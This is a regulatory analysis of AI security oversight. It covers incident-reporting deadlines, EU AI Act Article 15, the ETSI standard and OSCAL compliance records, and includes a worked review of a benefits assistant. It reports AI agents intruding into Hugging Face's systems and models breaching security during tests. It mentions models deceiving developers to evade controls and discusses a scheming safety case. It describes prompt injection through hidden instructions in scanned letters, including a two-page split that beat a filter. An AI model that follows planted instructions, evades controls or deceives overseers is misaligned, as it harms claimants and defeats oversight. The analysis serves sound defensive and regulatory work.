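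| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, severe incidents | 24 hours for a first warning | September 2026 |
| EU data protection law | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | 2018 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

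These definitions could exclude much of what happened in 2026. California's law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the law covers the agents at Hugging Face. In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the market, so they may not cover a research model that its developer never releases. For the benefits agency, the most useful duty comes from data protection law, which already applies to a leaked claimant file whether or not AI was involved.

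The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If a five-day rule had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, which would have cut the total delay from 83 days to 59. Of those 59 days, 54 passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

Australia did not require companies to report AI incidents, so they could decide for themselves whether to disclose them. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and it plans legislation for 2027. Reports differ on how firm the reporting duty will be. HeadTopics says the review recommended mandatory reporting within a set time, while UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, which relays The Guardian, says the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting.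 OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

If a regulator sets an early deadline, the first report will be incomplete. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. A regulator can ask for both the narrower investigation and the full one.

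### Why incident counts mislead

All three disclosures began when one victim, Hugging Face, noticed an intrusion. It published its account, OpenAI recognised its own agents, and Anthropic then searched its records. OpenAI's wider review after July also found the Medicare case. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the other cases might still be unknown. Public databases depend on the same disclosures. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, consists largely of an AI-generated summary of facts that Anthropic had already published.

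Incident counts also rarely include the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Anthropic is an exception, and its figures work out at one bad run in about 23,500. The data breach figures quoted by ANAO, Australia's national audit office, are more typical. They rose from 893 in 2023 to 1,113 in 2024, which may reflect a quarter more attacks or better detection and reporting. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

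A count of zero reported incidents can also mislead. If attackers break into ten systems and the regulator has a one in ten chance of learning of each break-in, the probability that it hears of none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If nobody has attacked a system, its clean record is no evidence of how well it would resist an attack.

Regulators can get more complete counts by looking for incidents themselves or by reducing the consequences for companies that admit them. A developer that searches its old logs, as Anthropic did, will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by number of incidents would penalize those that search. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That protection would have to exclude any negligence that led to the incident, or companies could rely on prompt reporting instead of securing their tests.

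## How standards turn a security requirement into a check

To check a system before an incident, an official has to know what to examine and what result to expect. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the details to standards.

Suppose the benefits agency starts using its assistant to assess who qualifies for a payment, which brings it under Article 15. A claimant could send a letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. The provider has to make the assistant resilient against such letters, and an official may have to judge whether it is resilient enough.

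### What the law leaves open

Article 15 sets a general requirement for an "appropriate" level, then says that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly stricter duty for accidents, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over what attackers try. On that reading, the provider faces a higher standard if the assistant approves a claim because a page was badly scanned than if it does so because a fraudster planted an instruction in the page.

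To find the right level of security for a system, the provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some risk if what remains is acceptable. These criteria don't set a numerical threshold. The state of the art also changes, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must keep reassessing what is appropriate. An unchanged system could fall below the required level because other companies' defences had improved.

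The choice of measure can matter as much as the level a system must reach. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy when inputs change, and Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 leaves the accuracy metric to the provider. Suppose a credit-scoring model assesses 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom will default. With honest applications, it catches 30 of the 50 and wrongly flags 20 applicants who would repay, so its accuracy is 96 per cent. With manipulated applications, it catches only 10 and still wrongly flags 20, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. The provider could report a loss of two percentage points, although the share of defaulters the model catches has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent.

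Article 15 also applies to whole systems, while most research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues argue that assessors must examine each component and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult because the components' failures may be related. Suppose the agency's filter misses 1 in 100 letters with hidden instructions, and the model alone would follow the instructions in 1 in 10. If the failures are unrelated, 1 letter in 1,000 succeeds. If the model follows the instructions in every letter the filter misses, 1 in 100 succeeds. Separate tests give the same results in both cases, so only testing the filter and model together can show which one applies.

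Some of the Act's terms have no settled meaning either. Article 15 requires measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities" but doesn't define them. Nolte and colleagues suggest calling a vulnerability AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules would remove it. The hidden instruction is AI-specific because such a program wouldn't obey a sentence in a letter. A database account that can open every file would be just as dangerous with either system, so it is an ordinary vulnerability, and ordinary security standards already cover access rights.

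Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues discuss the option of measuring how much a system's robustness varies over time. But an assistant that obeyed exactly a fifth of hidden instructions every month would show no variation, so a consistency check is useful only alongside a check of how robust the system is.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

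ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has written the most developed set of requirements for AI security. Its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. The standard's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Most assign the main responsibility to developers, to the operators who deploy a system (as the benefits agency would), or to the custodians of its data.

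The principles divide into 72 provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Forty-nine provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

Recommendations make up a larger share of the provisions on testing and monitoring, where a regulator most needs evidence, than of the rest. Principle 9, on testing, has six provisions, and only two contain a requirement (a "shall"). Principle 12, on monitoring, has four, and the only requirement is to keep logs, while analysing them is a recommendation. Across the other 11 principles, 46 of 62 provisions contain a requirement.

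Under Principle 9, developers have to test every model, application and system they release "as part of a security assessment process". Operators have to test before deployment, with the developer's support. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they use independent testers with relevant skills and that developers share their findings with operators. It also leaves it optional to check whether a model's outputs reveal non-public details of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system.

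A developer could therefore find that its model obeys a third of hidden instructions, release it anyway and keep the test results from the benefits agency without breaching Principle 9. Another provision would require it to tell the agency about threats it cannot resolve, but not how often the attacks worked. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

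The ETSI standard also lets the operator decide how much risk to accept. The operator has to apply controls to the risks it finds, but it may consider the cost of those controls and its own "corporate risk tolerance". The AI Act's test for the remaining risk is its effect on health, safety and fundamental rights. An agency with a high tolerance for wrong payments could follow the standard and still accept more risk than the Act allows.

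An official can check some provisions directly and others hardly at all.

| Provision | Requirement? | What an official could check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release hashes (short codes that change if a file changes) for model components shared with others | Yes | Recompute the code from the file received | Whether the original file was safe |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs | Yes | Compare the database account's rights with the assistant's tasks | Whether an attacker can misuse the necessary rights |
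| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Yes | Find the policy and send a test report | Whether the developer repairs what people report |
| Test systems before release | Yes | Find a dated record for the right version | Whether the system resisted the attacks |
| Design systems to withstand attacks | Yes | Attack the system | How much resistance is enough |
| Use independent security testers | No | Ask who ran the tests | How good the testers were |

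Hall, writing for the British government department behind the original code, says in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the standard contains "clear, testable requirements". That is a fair description of the hashes and the reporting policy, but it is much less accurate for the duty to withstand attacks, which comes closest to what Article 15 requires. No provision in the standard, including that duty, has a numerical pass mark.

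### The missing test method

ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against EN 304 223. The British technology trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the document was still in development in January 2026. EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative reference, so nobody needs it to claim conformity. Two assessors could use different methods and both report that a system conforms.

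ETSI has filled this kind of gap before. Its security standard for connected consumer devices also left manufacturers free to choose their own solutions, and a separate specification then set out how to assess the devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal cybersecurity office as saying the specification makes test results comparable. But the device standard addresses elementary attacks, such as guessing a weak password. An assessor can check whether every device ships with the same password, whereas an assistant's resistance to hidden instructions is a matter of degree and depends on who writes them.

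An assessor could turn the duty to test the benefits assistant into at least three different checks. The easiest is whether a test record exists. A better check is whether the record names the version now in use, covers scanned letters as well as typed messages, and describes what the attackers knew. The most demanding check also requires a particular result, for example that the assistant obeys none of 299 planted letters, which is the number of clean tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. All three checks fit the wording of Principle 9, but a provider with an insecure assistant could pass the first two.

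A provider gains a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only by complying with a harmonised standard, so even a completed ETSI method would not settle what the article requires. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the Act's standards by 30 April 2025. The two bodies' drafts include prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and the prEN 18229 series, which covers robustness. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes its own standard as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and names the CEN-CENELEC committee as responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act.

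Until the harmonised standards are approved, authorities have to advise companies without them. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers non-binding interim recommendations in its *Conformity assessment guideline*. Certifiers are also acting before the standards are ready. In October 2026, the British standards body BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

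The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks whose aims include security and resilience. Two other NIST projects are closer to security practice. The cyber profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and the control overlays adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. Both can help an organisation choose protections, but neither is designed to set a maximum rate of successful attacks.

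| Document | Status | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | An outcome without a level |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Adopted in December 2025 | Mostly processes, plus some features an official can check directly |
| ETSI TS 104 216 | In development in January 2026 | A method for assessing systems against EN 304 223 |
| CEN-CENELEC standards for the Act | Late; originally due in April 2025 | Technical detail for the Act's requirements |
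| NIST profile and overlays | Voluntary for most companies | Security goals and controls |

ETSI has also announced a report on generative AI that will apply the 13 principles to problems such as deepfakes and confidentiality. ETSI expects the report to be more prescriptive "where necessary", so it may supply some of the missing detail one type of system at a time.

### What practitioners want from an audit

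*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes what a method for auditing robustness should contain, and distinguishes an audit from a test. A test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. In an audit, auditors judge whether the tests and other evidence are good enough to support a specific claim about the system, and state the limits of that judgement.

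The researchers searched the literature, narrowed 2,890 records to 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements for an audit method from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2 per cent of the 5,504 ratings. Their comments led the researchers to add a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains, which nobody has rated. This requirement would matter a great deal to the benefits agency, because its provider rents the model from another company.

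This is good evidence that the list contains few items that practitioners think are irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about which items matter most, because Owotogbe and colleagues classify 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. A regulator with time for only ten checks would get little help in choosing them. People also readily agree that an audit should define its scope or document its limits. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real robustness audits, so we don't know whether audits that meet them find more weaknesses.

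### What automated checkers leave out

Small companies looking for a cheaper option may turn to online tools that promise to check compliance with the AI Act. One such tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. Most are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or model documentation.

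Ten of the 12 cover the rules on which systems count as high-risk, but only four cover Article 15. The difference makes sense because a few questions about a system's purpose can indicate its legal category, but no questionnaire can establish how well the system resists attacks. That requires evidence the user may not have.

Tools that return a compliance score may not have measured anything. Tao and colleagues found that the score can come from the user's own answers or from matching documents against a checklist. COMPL-AI, an academic tool, is an exception because it bases its score for resistance to cyberattacks on benchmark results, though the benchmarks' weaknesses also affect the score. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected.

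Tao and colleagues tested whether the tools give usable advice by entering six invented cases into eight questionnaires and collecting the 48 resulting reports. The reports contained 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", and 168 of these did not tell the user to take a particular step. That measure is too strict for tools that only promise to identify legal duties. If statements of a duty also count as useful guidance, the number of unhelpful sentences falls to 33. The researchers selected the tools in September 2025, so some may have improved, and they did not establish the correct legal answer for every case. But a provider that used most of these tools would learn that Article 15 might apply to it and little about how to comply.

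### Whether a standard should contain a number

The most direct way to complete a check is to write a limit into the standard, for example that no more than 1 per cent of planted instructions may succeed. Owotogbe and colleagues write that robustness results are hard to compare partly because attacks, data, metrics and acceptance criteria differ. A shared limit would remove the last of these differences. It would also stop a provider from deciding what counts as acceptable after seeing its results, and let an official who rejected a system point to a rule instead of a personal opinion.

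However, limits quickly go out of date. ETSI published the first version of its requirements in April 2025, adopted them as a European standard in December, and gave national standards bodies until the end of September 2026 to publish them. Any limit in the first version would have been 17 months old by then, and models can change a lot in less time. On OpenAI's automated test for planted instructions, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the far more resistant Astra would have met a limit of 4 per cent, so that limit would have given OpenAI no reason to improve on Sol.

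A numerical limit also gives developers a target. If the test inputs are public, a developer can train on them, as on any fixed list of attacks. Even if the inputs are secret, a developer can get a pass by repeating the test. Suppose the rule allows at most five successful attacks in 500 independent attempts. A system with a true success rate of 2 per cent, twice the limit, has a 6.5 per cent chance of passing once. If its developer runs the test ten times with fresh inputs and submits the best result, the chance rises to about 49 per cent. A developer whose system has a true rate of exactly 1 per cent, and who tests it once, has a 38 per cent chance of failing. The standard would have to set how many tests a developer may run and require the developer to report all of them.

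One limit would not suit every system either. A 1 per cent success rate may be tolerable for a shopping assistant that can only recommend products, but for the benefits assistant it could mean a fraudulent payment for every hundred letters an attacker sends. A standard would need separate limits for different uses, or a way to derive the limit from the harm one success causes and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

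ETSI (2026) announced another specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous assessment, because one-time audits are "no longer sufficient" for systems that keep changing. But a program that reassesses a system's resistance after every update needs a numeric limit to compare the result with, and if the standard doesn't set one, the provider will have to choose it.

Standards bodies could reduce the problem by separating the measurement from the limit. The standard would define what the attacker knows, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a success, since these change slowly. A shorter document, revised every year, would set the limits for each type of use. The benchmarks the Commission must encourage under Article 15 could supply the measurement. But providers would have less certainty, because a product could meet the limit when development starts and miss it at launch.

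A fixed limit is also more reliable for rejecting systems than for approving them. If the benefits assistant obeys the instructions in 30 per cent of a standard set of planted letters, an official can conclude it is insecure without knowing much about how the provider prepared for the test. If it obeys none, the official still has to find out whether the provider trained it on those letters and whether anyone has attacked it with new ones.

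## What a standard compliance record could contain

A compliance record can show whether a provider trained its assistant on the test letters, or whether anyone has attacked it with new ones, only if the provider has to include this information. Developers already produce several kinds of document that contain some of it, but none has everything an official would need to judge the benefits agency's assistant.

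### What existing documents establish

| Document | What a complete one can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation under Annex IV of the AI Act | Which tests the provider ran, when, and who signed for them | Whether the tests resembled real attacks |
| Framework and model report under the EU code of practice | How a developer assesses and limits a model's gravest risks | How a product built on the model behaves |
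| System card | Results the developer chose to publish | Results it left out |
| Bill of materials | Which components a system contains | Whether they resist attack |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine is running | Whether that software is secure |
| UK template for safeguard evaluations | Why the developer thinks its safeguards are sufficient | Whether a thief could copy the model |
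| Assurance case | How the evidence supports a conclusion | Whether the evidence is true |

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, this includes the metrics for accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other relevant requirements, as well as test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The only item specific to security is the "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could list its message filter there and leave out how many attacks got past it. An official could argue that attack results belong under metrics, since resistance to attack is one of the Act's other requirements, but the provider would still choose the metric.

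Under the EU code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models write a safety framework for the company and a report on each model. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits them to assess continuously whether their mitigations work. METR (2025) published a sample framework written to fit the code, with headings for security mitigations, their effectiveness, outside assessors and updates to the model report. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the security part covers the developer's infrastructure as well as the model and is meant to prevent theft and unauthorised access. The benefits agency could therefore use these documents to learn what it cannot check itself about its supplier. But the chapter applies to models, not AI systems, so the documents would contain nothing about the agency's scanner or database account.

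System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, follow no common format. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' public documents with a late draft of the code by collecting the relevant excerpts for each measure. An official comparing two cards has to do much the same. A card may also describe a different configuration from the one on sale. For example, OpenAI's attack results for GPT-6 Astra came from tests without the product's filters.

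A bill of materials lists a system's components, much as a food label lists ingredients. Software developers mostly use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, according to *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025), a draft NIST white paper. The list can include a hash of each component, so that anyone can detect a changed file. For an AI system, the components can include model weights and datasets. When someone finds a flaw in a software package, an official can search the bills to find every product that contains it. But even an accurate bill doesn't show whether a model obeys hidden instructions.

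The software that is running may also differ from what the provider shipped. With hardware attestation, a security chip in the server records a hash of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that stays in the chip. An outsider who trusts the chip's maker can compare the signed hash with that of the tested version, which could show that the assistant answering claimants today is the one the testers attacked. Other facts are harder to attest. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want software to check compliance continuously, which would require complete, current and verifiable information about each system. Some of that information, such as facts about training data, comes from suppliers who may not give outsiders direct access, and Marino and Lane call verifying it remotely an "open problem".

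The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closest to a record of whether mitigations work. The institute turned the principles into a template of questions, which developers answer by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers then list the safeguards, document the evidence for them, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or at least assess it. The template covers misuse of a model but not protection against theft, so a regulator would need it alongside the documents under the EU code.

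### Arguments that connect the evidence

An assurance case gives the reasoning that a list of test results lacks. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks that into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards prevent it, and that the system will behave well even though it could cause the harm. Developers of current systems have mostly relied on the first argument. The benefits agency can't use that argument if its assistant can open every claimant's file, so it has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

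Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safety case for an imaginary developer. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many answers each tester got against the hours spent. Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

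The developer then combines these hours with estimates of how long novices would persist to calculate how much the assistant adds to expected harm. The developer repeats the evaluation after release. If the forecast for the coming month approaches the agreed limit, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the limit is exceeded. The month is a placeholder for however long repairs take.

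Each step becomes a claim that an outsider can dispute. One claim is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the product's, and another is that the testers are more competent than the attackers. A reviewer who discovers that the testers were beginners knows which claim has failed and which conclusions depend on it. The risk figure is less dependable because some of its inputs come from expert surveys, and errors in those surveys carry through to the result.

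Outsiders can find serious gaps in an assurance case without access to the system. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It said a model would need both knowledge of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so, and that Gemini did not have enough of both. Six reviewers studied the published argument with little input from the company. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), lists basic facts they could not establish, such as whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and how long the argument would remain valid.

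Serious damage does not always require stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. An AI model with access to the same kind of system could presumably do as much damage even if it could not conceal its actions.

The review took about four person-months, or some 570 hours, nearly three times as long as the 200-hour attack test assumed earlier. Part of that time went on learning the method, but a regulator still wouldn't have time to review every system this way. Much of the work, though, was dealing with missing facts that the company would have had to supply on a standard form.

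*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes two dangers in standard forms. The first is that developers can treat a safety case as "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision they have already made. The paper argues that the case should begin with development, since an aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout the design, not just because it passed its tests. The second danger is that safety cases become fixed rules, when a good argument depends on the particular system. A sensible format would therefore standardise facts such as the version and the test results, and let the provider make its own argument from them.

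### OSCAL, model by model

NIST already has a format that could hold these facts. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) records security controls and their assessments as structured data that software can read. OSCAL calls each type of document a "model" (unrelated to AI models), and NIST's *Layers and Models* lists eight of them.

| OSCAL model | Contents | Example for the benefits assistant |
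|---|---|---|
| Catalog | The controls in a standard | Resist instructions hidden in documents |
| Profile | Controls selected and adjusted for one kind of system | The same control, with a limit of one success per 1,000 attacks |
| Control mapping | How the controls in two standards correspond | The matching provision in the ETSI standard |
| Component definition | How one component helps to satisfy controls | The filter checks typed and scanned text |
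| System security plan | How the whole system implements its profile | The filter's settings and the database account's permissions |
| Assessment plan | What assessors will test, when and how | 3,000 attacks on version 3.4 |
| Assessment results | Evidence and findings, with dates | No successful attacks |
| Plan of action and milestones | Faults and the schedule for repairing them | Restrict the database account by 1 June |

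Each document refers back to the ones it depends on, so an official can trace a failed test to the original requirement. NIST also expects software to use these links to detect a change anywhere in the system and start a new assessment.

Iorga and Nguyen compare OSCAL to the standard shipping container and promise faster, cheaper and more accurate audits. They work at NIST, which owns the format, and give no measurements of the savings. They also don't mention that a standard container can carry defective goods. Similarly, software can confirm that an OSCAL file has the right fields in the right places, but the entries may still be false.

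The agency would also need a catalog of controls for AI, but the overlays NIST is writing are late. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) scheduled drafts of the first two volumes for release by the end of the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and completion of the series for 2027 if resources allow. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

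### A prototype for AI systems

In April 2026, a Spanish team extended OSCAL to AI by adding 16 properties that a provider can attach to a control (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado et al., *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*). Four set the metric, the comparison, the limit and the severity of a failure. Five cover what the check applies to, when and how it runs, and what happens if the system fails. Another four link the check to a risk, its treatment, a company policy and an objective. The last three record why the limit and the remaining risk are acceptable, and whom the provider consulted.

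The software collects evidence while a model trains, so the record describes the actual training run and nobody has to reconstruct it months later. Seven probes gather information such as hashes of the data and the finished model, the software packages in use and the type of machine. If a control fails, the software opens an entry in the plan of action and can log the failure, issue a warning or stop the training.

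Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried this on a simple credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants.

| Measure | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two outcomes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between the sexes in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 0.795 | 0.70 | Pass |
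| Difference between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

These controls measure data balance, fairness and accuracy, but not resistance to attack. The model could pass all five even if an applicant could get a loan by slightly altering a few answers on the form. The software's library of 104 metrics covers fairness, privacy, data quality and performance, and someone could add an attack metric to it. But an attack result also depends on who attacked, with what access and for how long, and none of the 16 properties records those details.

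Even as a record of fairness and accuracy, the results need careful reading. A balance of 0.429 means that about 70 per cent of applicants had the same outcome, so a model that predicted that outcome for everyone would be about 70 per cent accurate, which is the threshold. The reported ratio between the sexes is also doubtful. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give underlying rates of 35.16 per cent for women and 27.68 per cent for men, which produce a ratio of 0.787, and that would fail. The two ratios may come from different calculations, but the file passed its automatic format check, and the discrepancy only shows when a reader divides one rate by the other.

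The second system was a medical imaging model that marks anatomical structures in scans. The software produced 37 rows of results for it, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't publish the values. They did not try the software on a language model. The paper discloses that Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops the software. His co-authors work at a university in Madrid. The code is public, so others can check what it does. The trial shows that software can produce valid OSCAL files for AI systems, but it did not test whether officials would make better decisions with them.

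### A sample record for the benefits assistant

The record below is invented and has some weaknesses a real one might have. The provider tested the assistant in March 2028, and an official reviews the record in May.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 0.1 per cent of attacks like those in set A make the assistant disclose another person's file |
| Version | Assistant 3.4, 2 March 2028. Hash of the instructions, filter, code and settings: 7c1e…b09a. Rented model: version name only |
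| Threat model | A claimant with a valid login who types messages, or an outsider who posts a letter that a clerk scans. Out of scope: staff, stolen logins, theft of the model |
| Mitigations | Filter on typed and scanned text. The database account can open every file (restriction due 1 June) |
| Test protocol | A program draws 3,000 attacks independently from set A, half typed and half in letters. Case files are made up. An automated judge reads the answers, and people recheck 200 |
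| Attack effort | Two experienced testers also attack by hand, for 60 hours on version 3.3 and 4 hours on version 3.4 |
| Result | Set A: 0 successes in 3,000 attempts, so a success rate below 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, for set A only. By hand: one success on version 3.3 after 41 hours, none on version 3.4 |
| Earlier runs | Set A on version 3.3: 0 successes in 3,000 attempts |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.8 per cent of 5,000 ordinary enquiries |
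| Tester's access and independence | Outside company, paid by the provider. Claimant accounts and the filter's code, but no access to the rented model's internals |
| Known failures | An instruction split across two pages of a letter defeated version 3.3. The filter cannot read handwriting |
| Change triggers | New rented model, instructions, filter, tool or data connection; any confirmed leak |
| Expiry | 2 September 2028, or the first change trigger |
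| Signature | Provider's head of security, with a digital signature covering the record and the test logs |

Much of this fits OSCAL without changes. An assessment plan, for example, has places for the subject of the assessment, the tasks and the responsible parties, according to the OSCAL Foundation's *Model Reference Documentation*. Recording attack effort and the tester's access would probably require new properties.

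### How an official would review the record

In a desk check, the official first makes sure that the record describes the assistant now in use. The agency computes the hash of its own copy, and the official compares it with the one in the record. The hash doesn't cover the rented model, because the provider has never had the weights, so the official also checks the developer's release notes. If the developer replaced the model in April, the record has expired despite the September date, and the review can stop there.

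If the model is the same, the official compares the threat model and mitigations with what the agency does. Claimants often write by hand, and the filter cannot read handwriting. The database account can open every file, so only the filter and the model protect the files. The official can tell the agency to restrict the account now instead of in June, which would protect claimants more than testing another 3,000 attacks.

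The official then checks the arithmetic. Zero successes in 3,000 independent attempts does give an upper bound on the success rate of just under 0.1 per cent, but only half of the attempts used letters, and zero in 1,500 allows a rate of up to 0.2 per cent for letters alone. The bound also depends on how the program chose the attacks. If it had written 25 versions of each of 120 templates, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the bound for all 3,000 would be about 0.34 per cent.

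The automated judge is a bigger problem. Even if the people who rechecked 200 answers found no missed leaks, the judge could still have missed leaks in up to 1.5 per cent of answers, or about 45 of the 3,000, so the recheck is far too small to support a claim of 0.1 per cent. An assistant that never opened the wrong file had nothing to leak, so the official can ask for the test's database log, which lists every file the assistant opened.

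The desk check also shows that expert testing was limited. The testers broke version 3.3 after 41 hours but spent only four hours testing its replacement.

**Rerunning a sample.** The official's staff check the reported result by drawing 300 new attacks from set A and running them on the current version, with test accounts and made-up files. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attack succeed. If it is 0.2 per cent, twice what the provider claims, the chance is 45 per cent. Staff can therefore detect an invented result with a rerun of this size, but they will often miss a modest exaggeration.

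One success wouldn't disprove the claim, because a system with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would produce at least one success in 300 attempts about a quarter of the time. Three or more would be hard to explain, because such a system would produce that many less than half a per cent of the time. Staff can also print a few letters with the repaired two-page attack, change the wording and check whether the repair still works.

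The desk check and the rerun would both miss a kind of attack that is missing from set A and that nobody thought to try by hand. The official also can't tell whether the provider repeated the test until it got a clean run and left out the others. The rerun wouldn't reveal that the provider had trained the filter on set A, because the new attacks come from the same set. If the developer changed the rented model without changing its name, the official would need an attestation from the developer to detect it. The signature lets the authorities hold someone responsible if the record turns out to be false, but it doesn't help them discover that it is false.

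### Gaming, secrets and controls that may not work

Providers can game a record without writing anything false, by choosing easy attacks or making a claim so narrow that it excludes the most likely attacker. Marino and Lane point out that an automated checker will pass a non-compliant system if nobody gives it the incriminating facts. Collecting evidence automatically may make this worse, because a provider can then produce hundreds of pages that no one in the company has read. The regulator can make gaming harder by writing the threat model for each type of system itself and keeping some attacks secret for reruns. It can also require providers to register each test before running it, so that an official would notice a missing result.

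A detailed record is also useful to attackers. From the sample, they would learn that the filter cannot read handwriting and that the database account can open every file. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that developers may withhold sensitive details from some of the parties involved and publish a redacted version. The provider could therefore publish the claim, version, result and expiry date, and show the rest only to officials. If it also published a hash of the confidential part, officials could confirm that they were reading the original.

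A regulator that collected thousands of confidential records would hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses in thousands of products, and anyone who broke into its systems would get them all. Leaving the attack texts and known failures with the provider would be safer. The regulator would keep only their hashes, and officials would read the originals on the provider's premises, though this would make each review slower.

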